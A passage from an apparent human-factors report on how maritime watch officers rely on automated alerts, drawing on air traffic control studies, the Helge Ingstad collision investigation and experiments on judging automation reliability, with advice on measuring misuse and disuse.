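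Misses probably change behaviour less at sea than in these experiments, because operators at sea seldom learn of them. The students saw after every trial whether the aid had missed something, and failures occurred in half of the trials. In the worked example, silence is correct for 9,890 of the 9,891 tracks that raise no alert at the lower threshold, and for 9,980 of 9,983 at the higher one. The higher threshold misses three times as many smugglers, but no operator could notice that difference in daily work, so reliance may stay high when it should fall.

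*The message matters* describes experiments in which participants searched medical images for rare cancers. They missed more cancers when a computer aid displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". Similarly, displaying "no threat" beside a vessel on a watch floor, instead of leaving the space blank, may reassure operators more than the evidence justifies.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

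Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for the cry-wolf effect in the real work of air traffic controllers. A conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft may soon lose separation, which means coming closer together than the rules allow. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

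Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues did not find that controllers at facilities with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones or responded to them later, although the laboratory work predicts that they would. Those facilities also did not have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

The controllers' early action may explain why the effect was absent. A controller who is already watching the aircraft on radar does not need to believe the alert to respond to the conflict. Dixon's students depended more on the aid because they had a gauge that was hard to read and a second task that needed constant attention. A watch officer following two ships in a narrow strait is in a similar position to the controller, but one with thousands of vessels on the chart is closer to the students, because most of those vessels will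 get no attention unless the software raises an alert.

The field study compared five facilities, so it cannot separate the effect of false alerts from differences in traffic or staffing. Its radar tracks also do not show how much attention the false alerts took from other work. The controllers' alerts were correct 53 percent of the time, much more often than the operator's alerts at the lower threshold in the worked example.

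Other alerts in air traffic control are less often useful. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted, and how often and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert may concern a real conflict that the controller is already resolving, so the 62 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 47 percent figure for false alerts. An earlier report for the FAA, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), recommended changing both the alert algorithms and how displays present alerts.

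The most extreme case comes from West African upper airspace. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, a predictive value of 0.6 percent. Part of the cause was that the system did not correctly align aircraft positions from different sensors. Raising the alert threshold would be a poor remedy for this fault, since it would hide some false alerts without correcting the positions. The paper also warns that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard those too.

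### The collision of *Helge Ingstad* and *Sola TS*

Switching an alert off is the most extreme setting, because it removes every false alarm and every hit. A collision in Norway shows what can happen when an alert is off and people do not compensate with their own checks.

At 04:01 on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the loaded oil tanker *Sola TS* outside the Sture oil terminal, in waters that the Fedje VTS centre monitors. Seven of the frigate's crew suffered minor injuries, and the frigate later ran aground and sank. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) describes the events up to the collision. The Norwegian Coastal Administration (Kystverket), which runs the VTS centre, also wrote a report, *Rapport etter sammenstøt mellom KNM Helge Ingstad og Sola TS*.

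The centre's monitoring software, C-Scope, combined AIS, radar and other sensors. It had several functions that could have helped the operator follow the frigate.

| Function | State on the night of the collision |
|---|---|
| Automatic display of identity, course and speed from AIS | In use, but the frigate was receiving AIS signals without sending any. |
| Manual plotting of a radar echo, which shows its course and speed | Available. The operator normally plotted vessels as they entered the area but forgot to plot the frigate. |
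| Automatic plotting of vessels without AIS in a chosen zone, with warnings and alarms | Not in use. The first Norwegian centre to use C-Scope had tested it and decided that it did not suit the work of a VTS well enough. |
| Dead reckoning, which estimates a vessel's position after the sensors lose it | Not ready for use. Trials had shown that it needed further development. |
| Display of encrypted AIS from warships | Available, but the frigate was not sending encrypted AIS either. |

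Accident Investigation Board Norway and Kystverket explain the rejection of automatic plotting only in general terms. The reason may have been false alarms, lost tracks, or the effort of adapting the function to a coast with many islands. The decision left Fedje dependent on the operator's memory for any vessel that did not send AIS signals.

The frigate had telephoned the centre at 02:38 to announce its route. The operator logged the call and saw a radar echo that was probably the frigate, but did not plot it when it entered the area at 02:50. According to Kystverket, the echo was weak at times and disappeared from the screen for 2 minutes and 40 seconds from 03:34. At 17 to 18 knots, the frigate travelled about 0.8 nautical miles in that time. An automatic plot might therefore have lost the frigate too, and the dead reckoning meant to bridge such a gap was not ready.

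At 03:45, the pilot on *Sola TS* reported that the tanker was leaving. The operator zoomed in on the terminal to check for conflicts with three northbound ships, which left the frigate, 5.8 nautical miles to the north, outside the picture. Just after 03:58, the pilot asked for the name of the ship coming towards the tanker, but the operator did not know it. The operator then plotted the echo, which took almost 40 seconds to show a steady course and speed. The operator remembered the frigate's call about a minute and a half after the pilot's question. The pilot reached the frigate by radio at 04:00, little more than a minute before the collision.

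An earlier warning could have helped prevent the collision. At about 03:50, when the tanker set its course out of the fjord, the ships were around 4 nautical miles apart and about 11 minutes from colliding. A simulation for the investigation showed that the frigate could have avoided the tanker by turning hard to starboard as late as 38 seconds before the collision.

The frigate's own system also raised no alarm about the tanker. Two of its functions could warn of vessels nobody had selected for tracking, but crews normally switched both off near the coast because they would have tracked many vessels there and raised many pointless alarms. The remaining alarms covered only selected vessels. The officer of the watch mistook the tanker's bright deck lights for a stationary object near the terminal, so neither the officer nor the officer's assistant selected it.

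Meanwhile, the four vessels the crew had selected set off 12 alarms between 03:47 and 04:01. A single vessel could set off up to six, because the system had three displays and each raised its own alarms. Between 03:56 and 03:59, the crew acknowledged five alarms about vessels on the port side, which the officer already knew about. Accident Investigation Board Norway considers that these alarms probably drew attention away from the tanker to starboard. The alarms were correct, so they would count as successes in a measurement of predictive value.

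The Board considers that automatic tracking could have been an additional safeguard against the collision, but probably only if someone had given it a lot of attention, adjusting its settings and acknowledging unnecessary alarms. In the Board's view, more active use of radar and AIS would have helped the crew more.

The alarm settings were only one of many factors. The frigate's officer of the watch had little experience and was responsible for training two others on the bridge. The starboard lookout position was empty in the minutes before the collision. The tanker's deck lights made its navigation lights hard to see, and its crew had not plotted the frigate on their radar. The VTS operator, on a first night shift after a long break, had not slept since the previous morning and did not tell other ships that the tanker was leaving. The Accident Investigation Board Norway made 15 safety recommendations,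 including nine for the Navy and two for the Coastal Administration. One of those two is to improve traffic monitoring, including staffing, tasks and technical aids.

The VTS operator's behaviour still resembles reliance in the narrow sense. Kystverket found that the operator focused on the vessels the system was tracking. The Board adds that AIS and electronic charts had encouraged people at sea and ashore to expect everyone to have a complete picture of the traffic, and that VTS operators therefore plotted fewer vessels by hand. Because the screen automatically showed nearly every ship, operators could more easily forget one that it did not identify.

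By the time the two reports appeared, Kystverket had begun controlled tests with the system's supplier to adapt automatic plotting to each area's geography and weather. It was also discussing better dead reckoning with the supplier and drafting guidelines with the Navy for warships in VTS areas, including the use of encrypted AIS. It planned to set new criteria for passing distances and for informing ships about tanker movements, and to propose English as the only language for radio traffic in these areas. Everyone in charge of local training at the VTS centres had completed an instructor course by April 2019. Most of the other measures were still planned or in progress, so they do not show whether automatic plotting can work well enough on this coast.

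### Narrowing the trigger

A watch floor can limit an alert to the most dangerous situations instead of using it for every vessel or turning it off. This raises the base rate among the cases the software examines, so there are fewer false alarms at the same threshold.

Traffic at Sture suggests how much a narrower trigger could reduce the number of alerts. According to the Accident Investigation Board, ships crossed a line just north of the terminal 12,579 times in 2018, or about 34 times a day. An alert for every crossing would soon annoy the operator. But a tanker arrives only about every other day, and presumably leaves as often. Suppose the software raised an alert only for an approaching vessel without AIS in the hour after a tanker reported its departure. On average, between one and two ships would cross the line in that hour, and most would be sending AIS.

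The true number of alerts would be somewhat higher, because the count of crossings omits vessels that do not send AIS, and waves and rain can produce false radar echoes. The rule would still have covered the frigate, which was about 20 minutes north of the terminal when the tanker reported its departure. If the radar had detected the frigate then, the alert would have come 16 minutes before the collision. The rule would miss a collision between two other ships on a night without tankers, so the operator would still have to plot vessels by hand at other times.

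Before putting such a rule into service, watch-floor staff can replay several weeks of recorded traffic, including bad weather, with different trigger settings. For each setting, they can count the alerts per watch, the minutes needed to check them, and the known dangerous situations that raised no alert. They should keep a separate count of repeated alerts about the same vessel, since merging these saves the operator time without causing any misses. Dangerous situations will be rare in the recordings, so the test should also include simulated ones, such as a ship without AIS whose radar echo disappears for two or three minutes.

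## Finding out what operators believe and whether they accept the advice

A watch floor can replay recorded traffic to find out how many alerts to expect, but not how operators will respond to them. It has to measure what operators believe about the software's reliability separately from whether they accept its advice, because an operator may estimate the reliability correctly and still reject correct advice or accept wrong advice.

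### A task that records both

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, measured both in a simulated ship-identification task. Most earlier studies had asked participants about reliability only after a block of many cases, whereas these participants answered after every piece of advice. Each case had the same steps:

1. The program highlights a contact, shown as a small white circle on a chart of the sea. The participant applies a set of rules to classify it as one of six types, such as a cargo vessel.
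2. The participant states how likely this classification is to be correct.
3. The automation recommends a type, and the participant accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The screen shows the correct type, the participant's decision and the automation's advice.
5. The participant uses a slider from 0 to 100 percent to answer the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

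Because of this order, the researchers have two numbers from before each participant decides whether to accept the advice: the participant's confidence in their own answer, and their judgement of the advice's reliability, stated after the previous contact.

Strickland and colleagues later reanalysed three experiments that used this task, two of them from the 2022 paper. In all three, the automation's reliability changed without warning in at least some of the groups. The last column of the table gives the judged reliability at the start, as estimated by a learning model fitted to the answers.

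| Experiment | Group | Reliability over successive contacts | Judged reliability at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 contacts, then 75% for 80 | 78% |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40, then 75% for 80 | 58% |
| 2 | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 each | 74% |
| 2 | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 each | 67% |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for all 160 | 69% |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 77% |
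| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 80% |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 84% |

### Estimates that lagged behind

Participants' starting estimates were mostly too low, especially when the automation was good. This is unsurprising in the first two experiments, where nobody had told them what to expect. In the third, they had read that the automation had been right 90 percent of the time in the past, but their starting estimates were still 6 to 13 percentage points below that. The slider returned to 50 percent before every answer, which may have contributed by pulling high estimates down.

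With experience, the average estimate moved towards the true reliability, but it lagged behind and did not fully reach it. The latest outcome strongly influenced the estimates, which were noticeably lower just after wrong advice than just after correct advice. This reaction was slightly misplaced in these experiments, because the advice that followed an error was more likely than usual to be correct. In the 90 percent phases of the third experiment, for example, the automation made exactly one error in every set of ten contacts, so the rest of the advice in a set was certain to be correct after that error, although participants did not know this.

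Hutchinson and colleagues also found that participants who had experienced a period of low reliability gave lower estimates of reliability later, when the automation was performing well again. Some of this caution is reasonable, because an operator who does not know that someone has repaired a fault has no obvious reason to disregard the earlier errors. In the group with the large drop, the automation was right for 120 of the 160 contacts, so a participant who averaged the whole session would have finished with an estimate of 75 percent, even though the automation was right for 90 percent of the last 80 contacts.

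A watch officer's estimate could easily be less accurate than these students' estimates. The 260 participants were undergraduates at the University of Western Australia taking part for course credit, and Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 of them because they seemed not to be engaging with the reliability question. The rest had only one task and learned the truth immediately after each contact. An officer has other work, may learn the truth days later or never, and usually hears more about some kinds of error than others. The automation's errors in the experiments were also unrelated to the features of the vessel, so participants could not learn which advice to doubt. An officer may know that the software does badly on a particular stretch of coast, and a single percentage would omit that knowledge, which is the most useful part of what the officer knows.

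### Comparing the advice with one's own answer

Participants were more likely to accept advice when they judged the automation to be more reliable than their own classification. An officer who decides this way and thinks the software is 80 percent reliable will accept its classification of a ship over their own when they are 60 percent sure of theirs, but not when they are 95 percent sure.

The principle is sound if both numbers are correct and the operator and the software make their errors independently. Let r be the reliability of the advice and c the probability that the operator's own answer is correct. The chance that only the software is right is r × (1 − c), and the chance that only the operator is right is c × (1 − r). The first is larger exactly when r is greater than c, so the operator should accept conflicting advice when r is greater than c and reject it when r is smaller.

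However, people may give the two numbers unequal weight. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people corrected grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI system. In each of 7,200 trials, the participant either accepted the AI's output or acted independently. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted acceptance better than self-confidence did. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence had a separate effect. According to the abstract, it reduced acceptance even when beliefs were held constant, but according to the introduction, it did not predict acceptance once the analysis accounted for beliefs.

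Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. An officer might likewise overestimate the accuracy of alerts about false identities because the same software is nearly always right about vessels entering a closed fishing zone.

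### Accurate estimates and poor acceptance

Whether operators accept advice depends on how they think the software's accuracy compares with their own, so misjudging either can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an officer correctly believes that the software is right 80 percent of the time, but believes their own accuracy is 90 percent when it is actually 70 percent. The officer will reject all conflicting advice and be right 70 percent of the time, when accepting all the advice would have raised this to 80 percent. Better information about the software would not help, because the officer's mistake is about their own accuracy.

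An officer who correctly estimates both their own average accuracy and the software's can still make poor decisions. Suppose half the contacts are easy and half are hard. The officer is right about 95 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones, an average of 75 percent, while the software is right about 80 percent of each. An officer who compares only the averages will always accept the advice and be right in 80 percent of cases. One who accepts it only for hard contacts will be right in 87.5 percent. To do this, the officer has to recognise which contacts are hard. An overall estimate of reliability does not show whether the officer can.

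An officer can also accept wrong advice while following a sensible policy. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, point out that someone who always follows an aid more accurate than they are will commit misuse every time the aid is wrong. A supervisor therefore cannot tell from a single accepted error whether the officer's policy was poor, and needs to look at a series of decisions, including those in which the advice was right.

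Hutchinson and colleagues also found that experience of unreliable advice made participants' estimates of its reliability diverge from how often they accepted it. After a spell of bad alerts, supervisors on a watch floor therefore cannot infer from officers' estimates how often they are accepting the advice.

### How advice enters a decision

Comparing r and c shows which decisions people tend to make, but not how the advice affects them as they decide. To study this, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had people judge whether two aircraft would come too close. They analysed the results of 24 participants, who each made 2,400 decisions over two days, half with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. Participants had eight seconds to respond. The researchers told them that accepting wrong advice would cost them much more of their bonus than rejecting correct advice.

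The analysis uses an evidence-accumulation model, which explains both which answer people choose and how long they take. Evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately from the moment the aircraft appear, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. The speed at which each builds up varies randomly from one decision to the next, so evidence for the wrong answer sometimes reaches a threshold first.

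Advice could affect this race by speeding up the answer it recommends (excitation), by slowing down the other answer (inhibition), or by changing how much evidence a person needs. The table illustrates inhibition with invented speeds and a threshold of 100 units of evidence. Its last two columns give the experiment's actual results.

| | Evidence for the right answer | Evidence for the wrong answer | Measured accuracy | Measured time for correct answers |
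|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50 units a second, 2.0 seconds to threshold | 30 units a second, 3.3 seconds | 89% | 2.0 seconds |
| Correct advice | 50 units a second, 2.0 seconds | 20 units a second, 5.0 seconds | 94% | 2.1 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 40 units a second, 2.5 seconds | 30 units a second, 3.3 seconds | 73% | 2.5 seconds |

In the illustration, correct advice inhibits the wrong answer, so people choose it less often but reach the right answer no sooner. Wrong advice inhibits the right answer, so people take longer to reach it and choose it less often. If advice had worked mainly by excitation, correct advice would have made people faster, but it did not. The fitted model showed both excitation and inhibition, but inhibition was much stronger, and the thresholds hardly changed. According to this account, participants still needed evidence from the display to reach an answer,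 because slowing one answer cannot by itself complete the other.

Together, the participants and the aid were right in about 92 percent of cases (0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 73), slightly more than either alone. When the advice was wrong, participants followed it 27 percent of the time. But they got 11 percent of comparable cases wrong without advice, so the advice accounts for only about 16 of the 27 percentage points. Counting how often officers accept wrong advice will overstate the harm done by the software unless the watch floor subtracts the errors they would have made alone.

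The participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that they differed more in how much they relied on the aid than in how well they recognised its errors. The trust they reported afterwards was not significantly related to the gain or the loss, although a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach significance with only 24 participants.

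More reliable advice can have a more direct influence. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 75 percent of the time with one that was right 95 percent of the time. With the less reliable aid, participants mostly used the advice as a check on their own processing of the display. With the more reliable one, the advice itself also counted as evidence for the answer it recommended. The size of this direct effect varied between people and was related to how much they said they trusted the aid. The same officer may therefore use a less reliable alert as a prompt to look at the display, but a more reliable one as an answer.

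Researchers use the model to infer these processes from choices and response times, and another mechanism might produce the same pattern. The penalty for accepting wrong advice may also have discouraged participants from deciding on the advice alone. Participants made each judgement in about two seconds with all the evidence on one screen, whereas an officer may spend ten minutes collecting evidence from several sources. Until recently, researchers applied such models only to simple decisions, and they have just begun to use them for more realistic work (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022, *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*).

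### What response times add

Two officers can accept the same share of advice but reach their decisions differently. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people recruited online to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from either an AI or other participants, and it was right about two thirds of the time. Overall, participants accepted 82 percent of correct advice and 26 percent of wrong advice, with no clear difference between the two sources in how often they agreed. But they responded 90 milliseconds more slowly when the advice supposedly came from an AI. In the fitted model, this delay reflected caution, meaning that participants required more evidence before answering. The delay persisted in a second experiment, in which the human advisers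 were supposedly expert radiologists.

A slow response can mean different things, though. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research methods, describes the common assumption that fast decisions indicate trust and slow ones a wish to evaluate the advice first. In the aircraft experiment, participants were slow when they gave the right answer against wrong advice, which is what a supervisor would hope to see. When there are too few decisions to fit their model, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues suggest looking for three signs together: correct advice raises accuracy, wrong advice lowers it, and correct decisions take longer when the advice was wrong. This pattern suggests that people are weighing the advice against the evidence.

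On a watch floor, telephone calls and interruptions would hide a difference of half a second. Very short times are more informative. If opening a vessel's track and the latest satellite image takes at least 40 seconds, an officer who accepts an alert after 6 seconds cannot have looked at both. The officer may still have had a good reason to skip this check, such as an anchor alert that called for an immediate radio warning.

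### Less checking of advice that is usually right

People often check automation less when it is usually right. In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that this happens mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts are also prone to it, and that simple practice does not prevent it. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which participants have nothing else to do. Strickland and colleagues suggest that under a high workload, operators may even stop tracking the automation's performance and rely on an earlier estimate of it.

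An aid can raise average accuracy and still create new errors. In an experiment described in *Automation*, participants with an aid were right about 89 percent of the time, and those without it about 84 percent. The aided participants did about as well as the aid itself, which was 88 percent reliable. But the aid was wrong about six events that people found easy to judge. Participants without the aid were right about those events 97 percent of the time. An aided participant who got one of them wrong had probably followed the aid or neglected the other evidence.

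Checking less is sometimes sensible. If software is right 98 percent of the time and a check takes ten minutes, finding one error takes about 50 checks, or more than eight hours. Checking may be worth that time before a boarding but not before a routine log entry.

Checking fewer alerts also distorts the officer's estimate of the software's reliability. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are correct, and the officer accepts all of them but checks only 20, chosen at random. On average, those 20 include 4 of the 20 false alerts. If nothing ever contradicts the other 16, the officer has seen only 4 errors in 100 alerts and may conclude that the software is 96 percent reliable. That estimate then seems to justify checking even fewer. Disuse can sustain itself similarly, because an officer who dismisses an alert without following it up will seldom learn that it was correct.

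### What to ask officers

The question from the classification task needs little change for officers on watch: "What is the probability that the next alert of this type will be correct?" Whoever asks it should first define "correct". They should also ask about each type of alert separately, because officers' impression of one type may affect their judgement of another. If reliability depends on the weather or the area, the question should specify these too.

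The answer box should start empty. A slider that starts at 50 percent can influence the answer, and it makes an officer who skipped the question look unsure. Because the latest outcome affects the estimate so strongly, officers should also answer at fixed times, such as the start and end of a watch, rather than just after an alert proves false. An average over several watches is a better measure of what an officer believes than any single answer.

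Officers also need to estimate their own accuracy. In a sample of non-urgent cases, the display can withhold the advice until the officer has recorded an answer and a percentage confidence in it. After enough cases, watch floor staff can compare confidence with results. If an officer is right only 70 percent of the time when about 90 percent confident, they are likely to reject too much advice, even if they judge the software's accuracy correctly.

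It is better not to ask for these numbers at every alert. The students had time to give two percentages for each contact because they had no other task, and being asked repeatedly may have made them pay more attention to reliability.

### What to log

For every alert, the system can record most of what is needed automatically:

- the type of alert, the area and the conditions
- the evidence the officer opened before deciding, such as the track or a satellite image
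- whether the officer accepted the alert, and how long the decision took
- how many other alerts were waiting at that moment
- the truth, if anyone established it, and the source that established it.

The list of evidence opened distinguishes two kinds of misuse. An officer who accepted a false alert without opening the satellite image may have lacked time or assumed that the alert was right. One who opened the image first had the evidence but misread it or gave the advice more weight. However, officers who know that the log records which images they open may open them without studying them.

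To measure how much officers rely on the absence of an alert, the system should also record how often they open tracks that have none. If they do this less often in busy periods and the unflagged traffic has not changed, they are probably leaving more of the search to the software.

In the sampled cases where officers answer first, the useful measure is how often they change their answer to match conflicting advice. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that researchers usually calculate compliance as the overall rate of agreement with the automation, but sometimes count only the cases in which the person's own assessment differed from it. In the earlier example, where the operator is right 80 percent of the time and the software 90 percent, the overall rate would be at least 72 percent even if the operator ignored the software completely.

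The hardest part to record is whether each alert was correct, and officers have to find this out for dismissed alerts as well as accepted ones. Suppose officers accept 100 alerts in a month and dismiss 900. A second officer with independent evidence reviews a random 50 from each group and finds that 30 of the accepted alerts and 3 of the dismissed ones were correct.

| | Reviewed | Found correct | Estimated correct in the whole group |
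|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted alerts | 50 of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Dismissed alerts | 50 of 900 | 3 | 54 |

By this estimate, officers dismissed 54 of the month's 114 correct alerts, a disuse rate of 47 percent, even though 94 percent of their dismissals were justified. They also accepted 40 of the 886 false alerts, a misuse rate of less than 5 percent. Reviewing only the accepted alerts would have revealed the misuse but missed the disuse, which is the much larger problem. The estimate of 54 is rough, because finding 3 correct alerts in a sample of 50 is compatible with anything from about 20 to 150 among the 900 dismissed. The watch floor should therefore combine several months of data before acting on this figure, and review more of the dismissed alerts than of the accepted ones.

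### Patterns that suggest misuse or disuse

No single measure identifies misuse or disuse, but some combinations point to a likely cause.

| Pattern in the record | Likely explanation | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's estimate is accurate, but the officer keeps their own answer in most conflicts, and the advice is usually right in them | Disuse through overconfidence | The officer's accuracy before seeing the advice |
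| The officer's estimate is far below the measured reliability, and correct alerts are dismissed unopened | Disuse, perhaps after an earlier period of bad alerts | When the estimates fell, and whether a fault has since been repaired |
| The officer accepts false alerts as readily as correct ones, within seconds and without opening other evidence | Misuse through lack of checking | How many alerts were waiting at the time |
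| The officer opens the evidence but still accepts false alerts | Misuse despite checking, or evidence that shares the software's error | How other officers judge the same cases without the advice |
| The officer accepts two types of alert equally often, although one is far more reliable | One general impression of the whole system | Separate estimates for each type |

To see how the measures work together, suppose an officer answers 200 cases alone before seeing the software's advice. The software is right in 170 cases (85 percent), and the officer estimates this rate correctly. The officer is right in 140 (70 percent) but reports an average confidence of 90 percent. They disagree in 60 cases. The software is right in 40 of these, the officer in 10 and neither in 10.

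The officer accepts the advice in 15 of the 60 conflicts, including 12 of the 40 where the advice is right. The final answers are right in 151 cases, or 75.5 percent. The software has helped a little, but accepting all of its advice would have made 85 percent of the answers right. The officer probably accepts fewer than half of the software's corrections, even allowing for the small number of cases (12 out of 40 gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 18 to 45 percent).

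The estimate of 85 percent, the rejections and the confidence ratings together show that the officer overrates their own answers. A supervisor would find nothing wrong from the estimate alone, and might conclude from the rejections alone that the officer distrusts the software. Because the problem is overconfidence, feedback on the officer's answers is a more promising remedy than further information about the software. In three experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), participants knew an algorithm's accuracy and received training and feedback that let them judge their own. Being able to compare the two encouraged them to use the algorithm selectively, which is what this officer needs to learn to do.

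## Noticing and handling a change in reliability

An officer who judged the software's reliability correctly in June may be wrong in July, even if neither the officer nor the software has changed. The hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on the data the software receives and on how ships behave, and both can change during a single watch.

### What changes reliability at sea

Bad weather adds false radar echoes and hides small boats, so false alarms and misses may increase together. *When AI adds noise, safety runs aground*, a Maritime Journal comment piece on AI in ports, says that AIS data there can be incomplete and that targets drop in and out. According to MarineLink, a system that has done well in the laboratory can later be affected by problems such as missing values and sensor drift, in which readings gradually move away from the true values.

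False AIS data may be deliberate or accidental. AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so anyone with the right transmitter can invent a ship or report a false position for a real one. Global Fishing Watch also warns that vessels can be misclassified by accident, for example because several use the same identity number.

Jamming of satellite positioning can affect many ships at once, as in the suspected events off Korea in late 2024. A program that flags AIS gaps then raises false alarms about ships that have lost their position, and a smuggler who switches off the transmitter at the same time is hard to tell from the rest.

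Reliability can also change when the sensors work perfectly but ships behave differently. MarineLink's *The End of Predictable Shipping* (2026) reports that disputes brought commercial traffic in the Strait of Hormuz to a standstill at various points. In the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, traffic fell 18 percent in August 2026, after the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, announced a blockade of Saudi shipping, according to the vessel-tracking company BigOceanData. The company counted ships by AIS, so part of the fall could be ships that sailed through with their transmitters off.

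BigOceanData did not measure the accuracy of any alerts, but the earlier worked example shows what such a change could do. In that example, 10 of 10,000 tracks were suspicious and the software's predictive value was 8 percent. Suppose traffic falls by 18 percent to 8,200 tracks, with 10 still suspicious, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 3 percent because many harmless ships now wait, turn back or take unfamiliar routes. The officer then receives about 255 alerts instead of 109, despite having fewer ships to watch. Only 9 of those alerts are correct, so the predictive value drops to 3.5 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor sign of the problem because it falls only from 99 to 97 percent.

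### Learning from each error

To find out how people track such changes, Strickland and colleagues analysed the reliability estimates that 240 participants gave in the ship-identification experiments. They fitted eight models to each participant's estimates, seven of them models of learning and one in which the participant learned nothing.

One of the simplest is the delta rule, which psychologists use to describe many kinds of learning:

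new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

The error is the outcome minus the old estimate, where the outcome is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong. With an estimate of 0.90 and a learning rate of 0.1, one piece of wrong advice lowers the estimate by 0.09, to 0.81. One piece of correct advice would instead raise it by only 0.01, to 0.91. Correct advice changes a high estimate very little because the person already expected it.

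Under this rule, an estimate is an average of past outcomes in which recent ones count more. The learning rate determines how quickly old outcomes lose influence. At a rate of 0.03, an outcome loses half its weight after about 23 further contacts. At a rate of 0.35, the last five outcomes carry 88 percent of the weight. A higher rate makes the estimate reflect a fault sooner, but also makes it less steady because it reacts more to bad luck.

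In the two-speed version, a person keeps two estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The person normally answers with the slow estimate. A difference larger than a threshold suggests that something has changed, and the person then answers with the fast estimate until the gap closes.

This illustration uses the average learning rates (0.03 and 0.35) and threshold (0.31) for the high-reliability group in the first experiment. Both estimates start at 0.90, a value chosen for the example.

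| Advice | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Judged reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.873 | 0.585 | 0.288 | 0.87 |
| Wrong | 0.847 | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.38 |
| Correct | 0.851 | 0.597 | 0.254 | 0.85 |
| Correct | 0.856 | 0.738 | 0.118 | 0.86 |
| Wrong | 0.830 | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.48 |

The first error leaves the judgement at 0.87, because the difference between the estimates is still just below the threshold. A second error in a row drops it to 0.38, and one success returns it to 0.85. The last row shows that a single error can also cause a sharp drop if it comes soon after others.

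Individual participants may not have had exactly these values. Someone with a threshold of 0.28 instead of 0.31 would have dropped to 0.585 after the first error. Participants' answers also varied around the model's predictions, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in this group.

Whether a sharp drop in judged reliability is sensible depends on how much reliability itself tends to change. Suppose the software is normally right 90 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance that a fault has reduced this to 70 percent. After two errors in a row, the chance of a fault rises to about 32 percent, and the best estimate of reliability is 84 percent. A drop to 38 percent would be a large overreaction. But if the fault would have reduced reliability to 30 percent, the chance of a fault after two errors is 72 percent and the best estimate is 47 percent, much closer to the model's 38 percent.

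### How well the two-speed model fitted

Strickland and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable number in a model. The two-speed model has four such numbers for learning and the simple delta rule has two, so the two-speed model was penalised more. It still had the best total score in seven of the eight experimental conditions and came second in the other. That exception was largely due to one participant with unusual answers, and without this participant the two-speed model had the best score there too.

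The simple delta rule also did fairly well, but its single learning rate could not fit two features of the answers at once. Estimates reacted strongly to the latest outcome, which requires a high rate, but followed lasting changes in reliability only gradually, which requires a low one.

The slider participants used to report their estimates may have favoured both delta rules over a model in which people change their estimate only occasionally, in steps. In the earlier research that supported the step model, the slider stayed where the participant had last left it. Leaving it there took no effort, which may have discouraged small changes. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50 percent each time, so participants had to move it even when their estimate had not changed.

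### Why assuming a fixed reliability did poorly

A Bayesian learner starts with a belief and updates it by the rules of probability. The version that Strickland and colleagues tested assumes that the automation has one true reliability that never changes:

estimate = (p + number correct) / (p + q + number correct + number wrong)

Here p and q represent the learner's initial belief, as if the learner had already seen p correct and q wrong pieces of advice. The formula gives every outcome the same weight, however long ago it occurred, so the model cannot reproduce participants' strong reactions to the latest outcome.

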